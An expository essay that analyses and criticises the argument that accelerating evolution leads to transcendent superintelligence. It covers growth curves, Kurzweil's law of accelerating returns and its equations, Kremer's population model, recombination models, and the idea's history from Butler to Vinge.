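# The argument that accelerating evolution leads to a transcendent superintelligence

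## What the argument claims, and the terms it uses

Since the nineteenth century, writers including inventors, mathematicians and a Jesuit priest have argued that the history of life on Earth is leading to minds far greater than human ones. Broadly, they argue that life, human culture and technology form a single evolutionary process. Its major steps, from the first cells through language and farming to the computer, have come at ever shorter intervals because the products of each step help bring about the next. Unless something stops this acceleration, they expect the coming steps to arrive within decades and then within years. They reason that because the process has been raising intelligence all along, one of those steps will be a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all domains. Some go further and expect a transcendent superintelligence,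 which lies beyond human understanding or control and which they often describe in cosmic or religious terms.

### The six premises

Taken apart, the argument rests on six claims.

1. Life, culture and technology are one evolutionary process. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), means this literally: he describes technological evolution as an outgrowth of biological evolution and a continuation of it.

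2. The major steps of this process have come at ever shorter intervals. To show this, an author draws up a list of milestones, the events that he or she counts as major steps, and measures the gaps between them. On the chart that Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, drew up, two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web.

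3. A feedback causes the shortening, because each stage speeds the next. This is the claim of accelerating returns. Kurzweil, in *Kurzweil's Law*, reduces it to a chain: evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use technology to create better technology.

4. The feedback will not meet a ceiling first. "First" matters here. Kurzweil accepts that each single method runs out of room, as the shrinking of transistors must, and he expects a new method to take over each time. He even names a final limit, the point at which intelligence has put nearly all the nearby matter and energy to use for computing. The premise is only that any such limit lies well above the human level.

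5. What the feedback raises is intelligence, so that a later stage will be a superintelligence.

6. That intelligence will be transcendent. The word has no settled technical meaning. Kurzweil mostly uses it of people who outgrow the limits of their bodies and brains, and he thinks that humans can already say meaningful things about life after that change. Other writers mean a mind that humans could not follow at all.

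These premises can fail separately. Technology may continue biological evolution even if the major steps came at irregular intervals. Shortening intervals would not prove that feedback was the cause, because people know far more about recent events than ancient ones, and that alone could crowd a list of milestones near the present. Even real feedback can reach a limit, as bacterial growth does when the food in the dish runs out.

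The steps to the fifth and sixth premises need more than acceleration. Steel output and travel speeds have both accelerated for long periods without making any mind more capable. Kurzweil himself names order and complexity as the things that grow on his charts of milestones, and he grants that neither brain size nor computing capacity determines intelligence by itself. An advocate therefore needs a further argument, to the effect that more order or more computation brings more ability to solve problems, and that this continues past the human level. (The fifth premise might also be true with the first two false. Engineers could build a superintelligence whatever the fossil record shows.)

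A machine could be superintelligent without being transcendent. It might outdo the best people at every task and still write proofs that they can check, and its operators might still be able to switch it off. To establish the sixth premise, an author has to show that a large enough gap in ability prevents people from either understanding the machine or controlling it. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the other.

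### Three kinds of growth

A good deal of the dispute turns on the shape of a curve, since "ever faster" fits several shapes that end very differently.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years equals 2^(*t*/10) after *t* years. It grows by about 7% a year in both the first decade and the fiftieth. It reaches 4 after twenty years and 1,024 after a hundred.

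In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows. An example is the formula 20/(20 − *t*), which also starts at 1 and reaches 2 after ten years. But the next three doublings take only 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years. The growth rate is 5% a year at the start, 10% in year 10 and 100% in year 19.

Logistic growth, whose graph is an S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and approaches a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000, and the quantity again starts at 1 and almost doubles in the first decade. It stays close to the exponential curve for half a century, then falls increasingly far below it.

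| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value | 4.0 |
| 50 | 32 | – | 31 |
| 100 | 1,024 | – | 506 |
| 200 | 1,048,576 | – | 999 |

The exponential and logistic columns are hard to tell apart from the first fifty years of data alone, so a record of past acceleration, however smooth, does not settle the fourth premise.

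Only the hyperbolic formula has a mathematical singularity, a date at which its value becomes infinite. The exponential formula doubles every ten years, so it doubles a finite number of times in any finite period and its value stays finite. The hyperbolic formula's doubling times are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, which add up to 20, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. As *t* approaches 20, the value passes every finite bound, and at 20 the formula divides by zero. The logistic curve cannot become infinite because it never exceeds its ceiling.

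The same difference shows up in the equations for the speed of growth. Write *x* for the quantity and suppose that

d*x*/d*t* = *k x*^(1+*a*),

where *k* is a positive constant and *a* measures the strength of the feedback. With *a* = 0, doubling the quantity makes it grow exactly twice as fast, and the curve is exponential. With any *a* above zero, doubling the quantity makes it grow more than twice as fast, and the formula reaches infinity after 1/(*a k x*₀^*a*) years, where *x*₀ is the starting value. The example above has *a* = 1 and *k* = 1/20, which gives 20 years. If *a* were only 0.1, the date would move out to 200 years, but it would still exist. A review of published models by Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points the same way: even small increasing returns, where output more than doubles when the inputs double, generally produce radical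 growth.

A rising percentage growth rate leads to a singularity only if the doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to converge. Kurzweil often writes of "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially. Growth of roughly this kind results if successive doublings take 10 years, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on. Those times shrink towards zero, but their sum increases without limit, so the value stays finite at every date.

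No physical process could follow the hyperbolic formula to infinity, because each turn of a feedback loop takes some time. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point about AI systems that improve AI systems in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He expects faster-than-exponential progress to end once the turns of the loop can't get any shorter.

### Two senses of "singularity"

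A mathematical singularity is a property of a formula. If a hyperbolic curve fits past data and goes to infinity in a certain year, the formula must stop describing the data by then, but this implies nothing about minds or machines. The technological singularity, by contrast, is a hypothetical period in which technological change becomes too fast or too deep for people to foresee or control.

Writers too often borrow the prestige of the mathematical singularity for the technological one, but Kurzweil distinguishes the two. He illustrates the mathematical idea with the function *y* = 1/*x*, which grows without bound as *x* approaches zero, and then says that his own Singularity is different. Mathematically, he sees "no discontinuity, no rupture". In his account, growth rates stay finite, and the change looks like a break only to people who have not enhanced their minds. The other source of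 the metaphor is the black hole, whose event horizon hides whatever lies behind it.

Even the technological sense covers several ideas. AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI safety, lists versions that stress the rate of acceleration, machines improving themselves, or how little anyone can know about what follows. It adds that AI alignment researchers no longer use the term much. *Models of Singularity* (2011) classifies the meanings and warns that writers often conflate things that may well happen in parallel but need not. It also reports that some critics would drop the word altogether.

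### A short history

The argument is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, had obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in the colony, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*. His letter proposed that a mechanical kingdom had followed the mineral, vegetable and animal kingdoms, and was advancing with "gigantic strides" while the others progressed slowly. He argued that machines were selected for their usefulness to people, much as animals were shaped by natural selection. Humans were thus creating their own successors, and would in time become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler thought the machines would treat people kindly because they would need people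 to feed, repair and reproduce them, but he ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) begins its chronology of the idea of superintelligence with this letter.

In the first half of the twentieth century, Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, argued that evolution is heading toward a final maximum of complexity and consciousness, which he called the Omega Point.

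The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam, published the year after von Neumann died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and people's way of life were changing faster and faster. The two men thought this seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He describes the conversation in one sentence, without dating it or quoting von Neumann directly, so the words that later authors attribute to von Neumann are Ulam's paraphrase.

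In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. He also described an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines better than people at designing machines design still better ones.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined these two strands. He wrote about a technological singularity in *Omni* magazine in 1983 and in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* in 1986. He gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium that March. Vinge thought von Neumann was still describing ordinary progress, while he himself considered the creation of greater-than-human intelligence essential. He saw four ways to create it: computers that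 "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge supported the forecast with an analogy from evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, but humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. He also distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which only runs faster than a human one, from a "strongly superhuman" mind, which differs in quality. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of thinking at a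 dog's level would ever produce a human insight. He allowed that the forecast might not come true, in which case, he wrote, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design.

Kurzweil put the law of accelerating returns at the centre of the argument. He presented it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), set it out point by point in the 2001 essay, and in 2005 extended it into a history of the universe in six epochs, in the last of which intelligence spreads through the cosmos. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he kept his 2005 predictions of human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045.

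## Why each stage of evolution might speed up the next

The claim of accelerating returns depends on each stage producing something that makes the next arrive sooner. The main proposed mechanisms are new levels of control, gains in efficiency, the recombination of existing parts, and the growth of populations that invent things. Some are much easier to state precisely than others, and not all could have operated before there were people.

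### Control over control

The physicist and computer scientist Valentin Turchin proposed that evolution advances through metasystem transitions, in which several systems come under a new level of control. He developed the theory with Cliff Joslyn and Francis Heylighen on the website Principia Cybernetica. Its page *Metasystem Transitions in Biology* says that a system first duplicates, and then something begins to control the copies. Multicellular organisms, for example, formed when dividing cells stayed together and came to act as parts of one body. Turchin and Joslyn (1993) describe the history of behaviour as a series of these transitions: control of position gives movement, control of movement gives the simple reflex, and further layers give complex reflexes, learned associations, human thinking and finally culture, which they define as the control of human thinking.

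In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), Turchin uses what he calls the stairway effect to explain why evolution might speed up. He imagines a baby at the foot of a giant stone stairway who tries for years to climb the first step and fails. Once the child is tall enough to climb that step, it can climb all the others, because they are the same height. Turchin's main example is toolmaking. Someone who has made a tool for working wood can make a second tool to shape the first and a third to improve the second. This process leads from stone axes to smelted metal, then to engines, and then to the automatic control of engines.

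The stairway analogy explains a long wait followed by a run of advances, but not why the advances within the run should come faster and faster, since a child who can climb every step may climb at a steady pace. Turchin also assumes that any qualitative change comes from a metasystem transition at some level of a system, a rule so broad that it is hard to think of an advance that would count against the theory. He calls the transition the "universal quantum of development", yet he grants that completely different factors drive biological and technical development. The argument for acceleration depends on a cause, and life and technology could share a pattern without sharing a cause.

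### Doing more with less

Heylighen, who works at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, offers one explanation in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*. Organisms, firms and technologies all need scarce matter, energy and time, so a variant that gets the same result with less of them tends to displace its rivals. He follows the designer Buckminster Fuller in calling this trend "ephemeralization". It reinforces itself because more efficient production frees people and resources for research, while better instruments and communications make each new idea easier to develop, test and pass on.

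Heylighen's most dramatic figures concern communication. A 10,000-byte letter that spent a month on horseback travelled at about 0.03 bits per second. The telegraph managed about 3 bits per second, the first links between computers in the 1960s carried 300, and optical fibre carries billions. He puts the total gain at some 100 billion times in 200 years. Communication is only one input to innovation, though, and these figures don't measure how much extra innovation results from speeding it up. Nobody thinks that people now invent things 100 billion times faster. Heylighen himself remarks that a discovery published online is likely to be buried under masses of less relevant material.

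The other half of his account is about coordination. Biologists who studied termites use the word "stigmergy" for cooperation through traces left in a shared environment. An animal crossing a field flattens the grass, others follow because the walking is easier, and a path forms that none of them planned. Wikipedia grows in a similar way, as strangers correct and extend each other's text. A solution that one person or animal finds stays in the shared medium, where others can use and improve it. This creates pressure to improve the medium too, and a better medium speeds up whatever passes through it, including ideas for improving it again.

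Because this feedback runs through a network, Heylighen expects a superintelligence to form there rather than inside a single machine. He compares the web to a nervous system. Links that people find useful attract more links, much as use strengthens the connections between neurons, and people who edit a shared page combine knowledge that none of them has alone. He expects humanity, its technologies and most of the surrounding ecosystems to become one system directed by a "global brain". He considers this a metasystem transition, like the one that produced multicellular organisms, and thinks people cannot currently imagine how intelligent and aware the resulting system would be.

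In his reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen challenges the rival view that an AI system could amplify its own intelligence. He argues that intelligence depends on a rich exchange with the outside world through senses and action, so a closed system could not produce it. This is a fair objection to a closed machine, but it gives no reason why a machine that runs experiments, operates equipment and reads what people publish could not surpass the network around it. Advocates of acceleration thus disagree about whether the superior mind will be a machine, as in Good's intelligence explosion, or will have people among its parts, as Heylighen forecasts.

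### New things from old parts

A third proposal is that evolution speeds up because it reuses what it has already made. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) applies this idea to both life and technology. The biological part of the argument comes from evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how an organism's development from its genes affects how its species can evolve. Many genes and cell processes that proved useful early on are still shared by very distantly related species. Later evolution has mostly changed where, when and how strongly organisms use them.

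The eye is a good example of evolution reusing existing parts. According to Erden, the vertebrate eye combined light-sensitive cells that had earlier served simple purposes such as moving in response to light, a lens derived from skin tissue, and nerve circuits descended from older sensory ones. An experiment on fruit flies shows how small a change such reuse can require. A gene called *Eyeless* normally helps to form the eyes in the fly's head. When researchers activated it in the wing, eye-like structures with light-sensitive cells grew there. The fly could not see with them because they lacked the necessary connections to the nervous system, but a small change in one gene's activity had been enough to make them grow.

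Turchin's example from technology is the stone-tipped spear. People already had sharp stones and wooden spears, but they had to see that the two could be parts of one tool. He does not think this step was obvious. He notes that the people of Tasmania had stone cutting tools and wooden spears but never fixed a stone to a handle.

Reuse can produce acceleration because possible combinations increase faster than the parts do. Ten parts form 45 different pairs, and twenty parts form 190. Larger combinations increase faster still, since a set of *M* objects has 2^*M* − *M* − 1 combinations of two or more. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, worked out what follows if every one of these yields a new object at each step. Starting from two objects, the totals run 3, 7, 127 and then about 10^38. ("TAP" stands for the theory of the adjacent possible, the biologist Stuart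 Kauffman's idea that what can appear next depends on what already exists.)

Most combinations fail, and the equation allows for this. If one in a hundred succeeds, the explosion comes after 85 steps instead of five, and if one in ten thousand succeeds, it comes after 7,800, with little visible change for most of that time. Objects also disappear, as species and crafts do. If one combination in a hundred succeeds, losing 0.1% of the objects at each step delays the explosion only to step 94, but losing 1% prevents it, and the collection shrinks to nothing. Recombination therefore leads to acceleration only where new combinations outpace losses, and the mathematics cannot establish whether they did in early life.

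Some enthusiasts see this pattern as a law of nature. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) claims that the equation roughly fits the growth in the number of species over 4 billion years and the growth in the number of technologies over 2.6 million years, and infers that it captures something fundamental about complexity. A rough fit is weak evidence for that, because the equation produces a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, and many unrelated processes would have roughly the same shape.

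Organisms also combine far less freely than inventions. As Cortês and colleagues point out, dogs evolve through mutation and by breeding with other dogs, not by merging their genome with that of a coffee bean they chewed. The researchers therefore tried a version in which changes to single objects are common and combinations are rare. The total then grew almost perfectly exponentially for about 200 steps, with practically no sign that it would explode once combinations took over.

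Technology has not followed the explosive version either, at least as far as patents can show. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, examined American patents and the codes that classify their technologies. The number of patents rose exponentially with the number of codes, as one would expect if inventors were combining known technologies. But the number of codes grew linearly until 1980, so the number of patents grew at a roughly constant percentage rate for most of the twentieth century. Exponential growth of that kind has no mathematical singularity. Combination can produce a singularity only if new combinations become parts for further combinations quickly enough.

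### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer modeled this feedback mathematically in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His two main assumptions are that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size, and that an invention costs the same to devise however many people will use it. A population twice as large should therefore improve its technology twice as fast.

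The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Kremer assumes that technology limited population for most of history. When an improvement raised incomes, the population grew until incomes fell back to their old level. If the amount of land is fixed and total output is *A N*^(2/3), where *A* is the level of technology and *N* is the number of people, then income per person is *A*/*N*^(1/3). This stays constant only if *N* rises in proportion to *A*³, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

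Together the assumptions make the percentage growth rate of the population proportional to its size. If *C* is a constant that is smaller when the feedback is stronger,

d*N*/d*t* = *N*²/*C*.

To solve this, divide both sides by *N*²:

(1/*N*²) d*N*/d*t* = 1/*C*.

The left-hand side is the rate at which 1/*N* falls. So 1/*N* falls by the same amount, 1/*C*, every year, and anything that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date. Call that date *t*\*. At any earlier time *t*, there are *t*\* − *t* years still to go, so 1/*N* = (*t*\* − *t*)/*C*. Turning both sides upside down gives

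*N* = *C*/(*t*\* − *t*).

This is hyperbolic growth, and *t*\* is its mathematical singularity. In Kremer's data, the annual growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, which makes *C* about 200 billion person-years. With that value, the population takes 100 years to grow from one billion to two, then another 50 to reach four and another 25 to reach eight. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used nearly the same formula to predict, presumably in jest, that the population would become infinite in November 2026.

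Kremer compared the model with estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, 0.037% from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it was about 2%. The early population figures are educated guesses, but the growth rates differ so much that even big errors would not remove the differences.

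Still, more than one story could explain a single rising curve, so Kremer also looked for societies that had developed apart. Around 10,000 BC, as the ice age ended, rising seas nearly eliminated contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people make more inventions, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the ranking by technology matched the ranking by land area exactly. On Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, the last inhabitants had died out. If size made no difference, the five regions would fall into that order by chance only once in 120 times. (The details are less certain than the ranking. Kremer lists fire-making among the skills that the Tasmanians lacked, while Turchin writes that they made fire by friction.)

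This is better evidence than the curve because it tests the proposed cause as well as the shape. But it covers only five regions, which also differed in climate and in the wild plants and animals that people could domesticate. The model predicts the ranking of the regions better than their population densities. To reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer had to assume a feedback about six times as strong as the one in his world data. Even then, the model predicted 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with the estimate of 0.36 that he used.

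One of Kremer's side results is important for the claim of accelerating returns. He asked whether technology could have sped up its own growth regardless of population size. This would match the history of population only if doubling the level of technology made its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but no such jump in its growth rate followed. In Kremer's model, the feedback therefore depends on the number of inventors. It weakens once rising incomes lead parents to have fewer children, and keeping it at full strength after that would require a new supply of inventors.

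### One process or several

Genetic change, cultural learning and engineering all involve variation, selection and copying, so in that broad sense they are all evolution. They differ in details that affect their speed.

| | Genes | Cultural learning | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| How variants arise | Mutation and the reshuffling of parents' genes, without foresight | Copying errors, lucky discoveries and deliberate changes | Design toward a stated goal, with models and tests |
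| What can combine | In animals, mostly genes from the same species | Ideas from any people in contact | Almost any known device or idea |
| What selects among them | Survival and reproduction | People's choice of what and whom to imitate, and the success of groups | Tests, costs, buyers and rules |
| How fast copies spread | Over generations, from parent to offspring | Within a lifetime, between any two people who meet | Within seconds for a digital design, though factories take years to build |

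The mechanisms described above depend on these differences. Recombination is much less restricted in engineering than in animal breeding. Heylighen regards evolution as one learning process, but he notes that even within human history, people once had to wait for chance discoveries, whereas since the seventeenth century they have searched for new techniques systematically. A feedback that relies on deliberate search cannot have sped up evolution before such search began.

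Kremer's feedback is the best supported of the four, but his own paper suggests that it did not operate as far back as the Cambrian period. That period began about 540 million years ago, and most of the main animal groups appear in the fossil record during its first few tens of millions of years. Kremer starts his data with *Homo erectus* because that species made tools and should therefore fit the model. He notes that in biologists' models, animal populations grow exponentially when food is unlimited, but when it is limited their growth slows as numbers rise. A larger trilobite population needed more food, and trilobites were unlikely to invent a way of producing it. A larger population does produce more mutations, and may adapt somewhat faster as a result. But a useful mutation benefits only the descendants of the animal that carried it, whereas a farming technique can spread to anyone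 who sees it used.

Bellina and colleagues make a related point with equations. The *rate* of new events follows a hyperbola in lists of milestones, whereas the *number* of people follows one in the population record. They obtain the first pattern from combinations of every size and the second from pairs alone, and they conclude that earlier authors were wrong to attribute both to the same process. Their models show that two curves heading for infinity at about the same date may have different origins, but not what caused either one, because they chose each model to fit its curve. The infinities also disappear when the researchers let time pass in steps instead of continuously.

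Recombination applies to earlier stages of evolution than Kremer's loop does. Erden cites the duplication of *Hox* gene clusters, groups of genes that help lay out the body, which allowed early vertebrates to develop more complex and varied anatomies. But Erden also grants that the periods between the main landmarks in the history of life are comparable, though they shorten somewhat. The supposed acceleration is in how much complexity and capability each step added. Erden calls this "exponential" as a conceptual description, not one based on a measured curve.

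Defenders of a single process can reasonably reply that each new way of storing information runs faster than the last, even if no one mechanism operated throughout. Genes, which store what worked for an animal's ancestors, change over generations, while a brain stores what the animal itself has learned and can change in seconds. Speech and writing carry that knowledge to other people, and computers copy it around the world almost at once. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) argue similarly that nervous systems evolved to model complex, fast-changing surroundings more quickly than genetic change could, and that technology continues the trend. They also describe a feedback in which people who understand their surroundings better can alter them more, and the altered surroundings present new problems. Farming, for instance, led to settlements, which needed storage, buildings, waste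 disposal and trade.

The reply gives a believable reason why the pace should pick up after each change of medium, but it does not explain why each change should come sooner than the last. Fast copying is not enough. Some bacteria can divide every twenty minutes, yet most bacteria are still single cells after more than three billion years. Veitas and Weinbaum date their process from the first toolmakers, about 2.5 million years ago. More than 99.9% of the history of life had passed by then, so any earlier acceleration must have had some other cause.

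## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil thinks that one law explains why both biological evolution and technology speed up. He has restated it several times since the 1990s, and its scope has changed. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he applied it to living things, to technology in general and to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The book also contains a broader "Law of Time and Chaos". *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) points out that he extended this broader law to the history of the universe and the development of a single organism.

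Kurzweil states the law most fully in his 2001 essay. He starts from a feedback loop in which the more capable methods produced by one stage of evolution help to create the next. He concludes that the rate of progress rises exponentially, and so do the "returns", meaning the speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power of the process. He says that "order", which he defines as how well information fits a purpose, also increases. For living things the purpose is survival, and by that definition it is hard to say why a whale should have more order than a bacterium. Kurzweil then adds a second feedback loop. As a process such as computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Any particular method eventually reaches its limits, and he expects another to replace it.

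In a shorter version for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil stressed that innovators try to improve things by multiples, so that innovation is "multiplicative, not additive". The 2005 book defines the law as the inherent acceleration of evolution, with technology continuing the evolutionary process. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) states it more narrowly, saying that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes it easier to design the next. This narrower claim could be true of computer chips even if nothing similar ever happened in biological evolution.

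Kurzweil also estimated in 2001 that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every ten years, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate. The total is 20,460 if each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, with the first at double the starting rate, the second at quadruple, and so on up to 1,024 times. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. The bigger problem is that there is no agreed unit for a year's worth of progress.

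### The six epochs

Kurzweil connects the law to the history of the universe by dividing that history into six epochs, each with its own way of storing information.

| Epoch | Information | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of matter itself | Atoms, then molecules |
| 2. Biology | A record of evolution's experiments with living things | DNA |
| 3. Brains | What animals sense and learn and, in humans, abstract models of the world | Patterns in networks of neurons |
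| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software, and human records | Human-made media, from papyrus to hard drives |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Human knowledge and skill combined with that of machines | Brains linked to computers |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Knowledge and intelligent processes | Ordinary matter and energy, reorganised for computing |

Kurzweil calls the link between epochs "indirection", meaning that evolution creates a capability in one epoch and uses it to bring about the next. For example, evolution through DNA produced brains, and human brains, with the help of thumbs, produced technology. In 2024 he placed humanity in the fourth epoch. He expects the fifth to begin when an AI system passes the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to identify the machine.

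The last two epochs are forecasts, so the record contains only three transitions. The scheme also gives the order of the epochs but not their timing. Brains may have been necessary for technology, but that does not establish how long technology should take to follow. Kurzweil bases his claims about speed on his charts of milestones and on a comparison between brains and computers. He writes that the most advanced mammals added about one cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, while computers were doubling their capacity roughly every year. But a volume of tissue and a number of calculations are different quantities.

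Armstrong and colleagues tested the law by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. A few more meteor impacts or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed complex life by millions of years or more. The ancient Greeks might have begun a small industrial revolution, or a worse Black Death might have prevented the European one. If a law fixed the pace of evolution, most of what biologists and historians believe about such accidents would have to be wrong. The researchers looked for evolutionary biologists or cosmologists who endorsed the law and found none. They concluded that the law is "almost certainly in error" as an account of all evolution. A defender could claim only a looser tendency that accidents delay but do not stop, which is more believable but cannot be used to predict dates. Armstrong and colleagues find the law much more plausible as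 a description of recent computing, because it is hard to imagine a few accidents that would have disrupted the whole trend without destroying technological civilisation.

### The equations

Computing is also the case for which Kurzweil works out the mathematics, in the appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). The model has three variables:

- *V* is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost.
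- *W* is "world knowledge", limited to knowledge about how to design and build computers.
- *t* is time.

The first assumption is that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

*V* = *c*₁*W*.

The second is that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power, because better computers help people to design computers:

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*.

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives

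d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*,

so knowledge grows in proportion to itself. The solution is

*W* = *W*₀ e^(*c*₁*c*₂*t*),

where *W*₀ is the knowledge at the start and e is about 2.718. This is ordinary exponential growth. Suppose that *W*₀ = 1, *c*₁ = 1 and *c*₂ = 0.1, with time in years. Knowledge then reaches 2.7 after ten years, 7.4 after twenty and 148 after fifty. It doubles about every seven years for ever, and computing power doubles with it.

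Kurzweil thought the record showed something faster. By his reckoning, the time that computing power per dollar took to double fell from three years in the decades before 1950 to two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and to one year by the end of the century. He therefore added *N*, the resources that people spend on computing, and assumed that they grow exponentially too:

*N* = *c*₃ e^(*c*₄*t*),

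where *c*₃ is the spending at the start and *c*₄ is its growth rate. Knowledge now grows in proportion to the total amount of computing, which is the spending multiplied by what each unit of spending buys:

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃ e^(*c*₄*t*) *W*.

Dividing both sides by *W* shows what has changed. The percentage growth rate of knowledge used to be the constant *c*₁*c*₂. It is now *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃ e^(*c*₄*t*), which itself rises exponentially. Adding up that rate from the start to time *t* gives the total rise in the logarithm of *W*, and so

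*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄)(e^(*c*₄*t*) − 1)],

where exp[*x*] means e to the power *x*. This is the double exponential. Keep the earlier numbers, set *c*₃ = 1 and let spending grow at 5% a year, so that *c*₄ = 0.05. The growth rate of knowledge starts at 10% a year, as before, but reaches 27% in year 20 and 122% in year 50. Knowledge itself reaches 3.7 after ten years, 31 after twenty and about 5.2 billion after fifty.

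Neither formula has a mathematical singularity, because e^(*c*₄*t*) is finite at any date, and so is e raised to that power. But a finite value may still be physically impossible. In the second example, *W* reaches about 10^128 after a century, and since *V* is proportional to *W*, a dollar would have to buy 10^128 times as much computing as at the start.

### What happens if the assumptions change

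Sandberg sets Kurzweil's model beside many others in his survey, and the comparison shows how much depends on one exponent. He writes the growth of knowledge as

d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^*φ*,

where *X* is knowledge, *g* is a positive constant and *φ* describes the returns. This is the earlier equation for the speed of growth with *φ* in place of 1 + *a*, so *φ* = 1 gives Kurzweil's first model and anything higher gives a mathematical singularity. If *φ* is below 1, doubling the knowledge less than doubles the speed at which it grows. In the table, every row starts from 1 and grows at 10% a year to begin with.

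| Assumption | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns (*φ* = 0.5) | 2.3 | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| Constant returns (*φ* = 1) | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 | 22,026 |
| Constant returns, with spending that grows 5% a year | 3.7 | 31 | 5.2 billion | about 10^128 |
| Slightly increasing returns (*φ* = 1.1) | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 | infinite |
| Strongly increasing returns (*φ* = 2) | infinite | – | – | – |

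In year 50 the double exponential is about five million times higher than the curve with *φ* = 1.1, although only the second curve ever becomes infinite. For anyone living through the change, the size of the constants may matter more than whether the curve has a mathematical singularity.

Sandberg finds a weak point in the second model, which makes spending grow at a fixed rate whatever happens to knowledge. If better computers make the economy richer, or attract more money to computing, spending should depend on *W*. Any such positive feedback raises the exponent above 1 and gives the model a singularity. Kurzweil's own wording of the law includes this feedback, since he writes that people commit greater resources to a process *because* it has become more effective. His equations stay finite only because they leave it out.

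His reason for preferring the finite version is partly physical. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he shows that d*W*/d*t* = *W*² leads to a singularity, and comments that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He also offers a second route to the double exponential, through networks. If the internet doubles in size, he argues, its value to each user rises, but only with the logarithm of the number of users. He carries this over to knowledge and obtains

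d*W*/d*t* = *W* + *W* ln *W*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is a double exponential. This is a delicate place to stop, because if one squares the logarithm, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did in a variant that Sandberg reports, the singularity returns. It is also a long step from the value of a network to the speed at which engineers learn to build chips.

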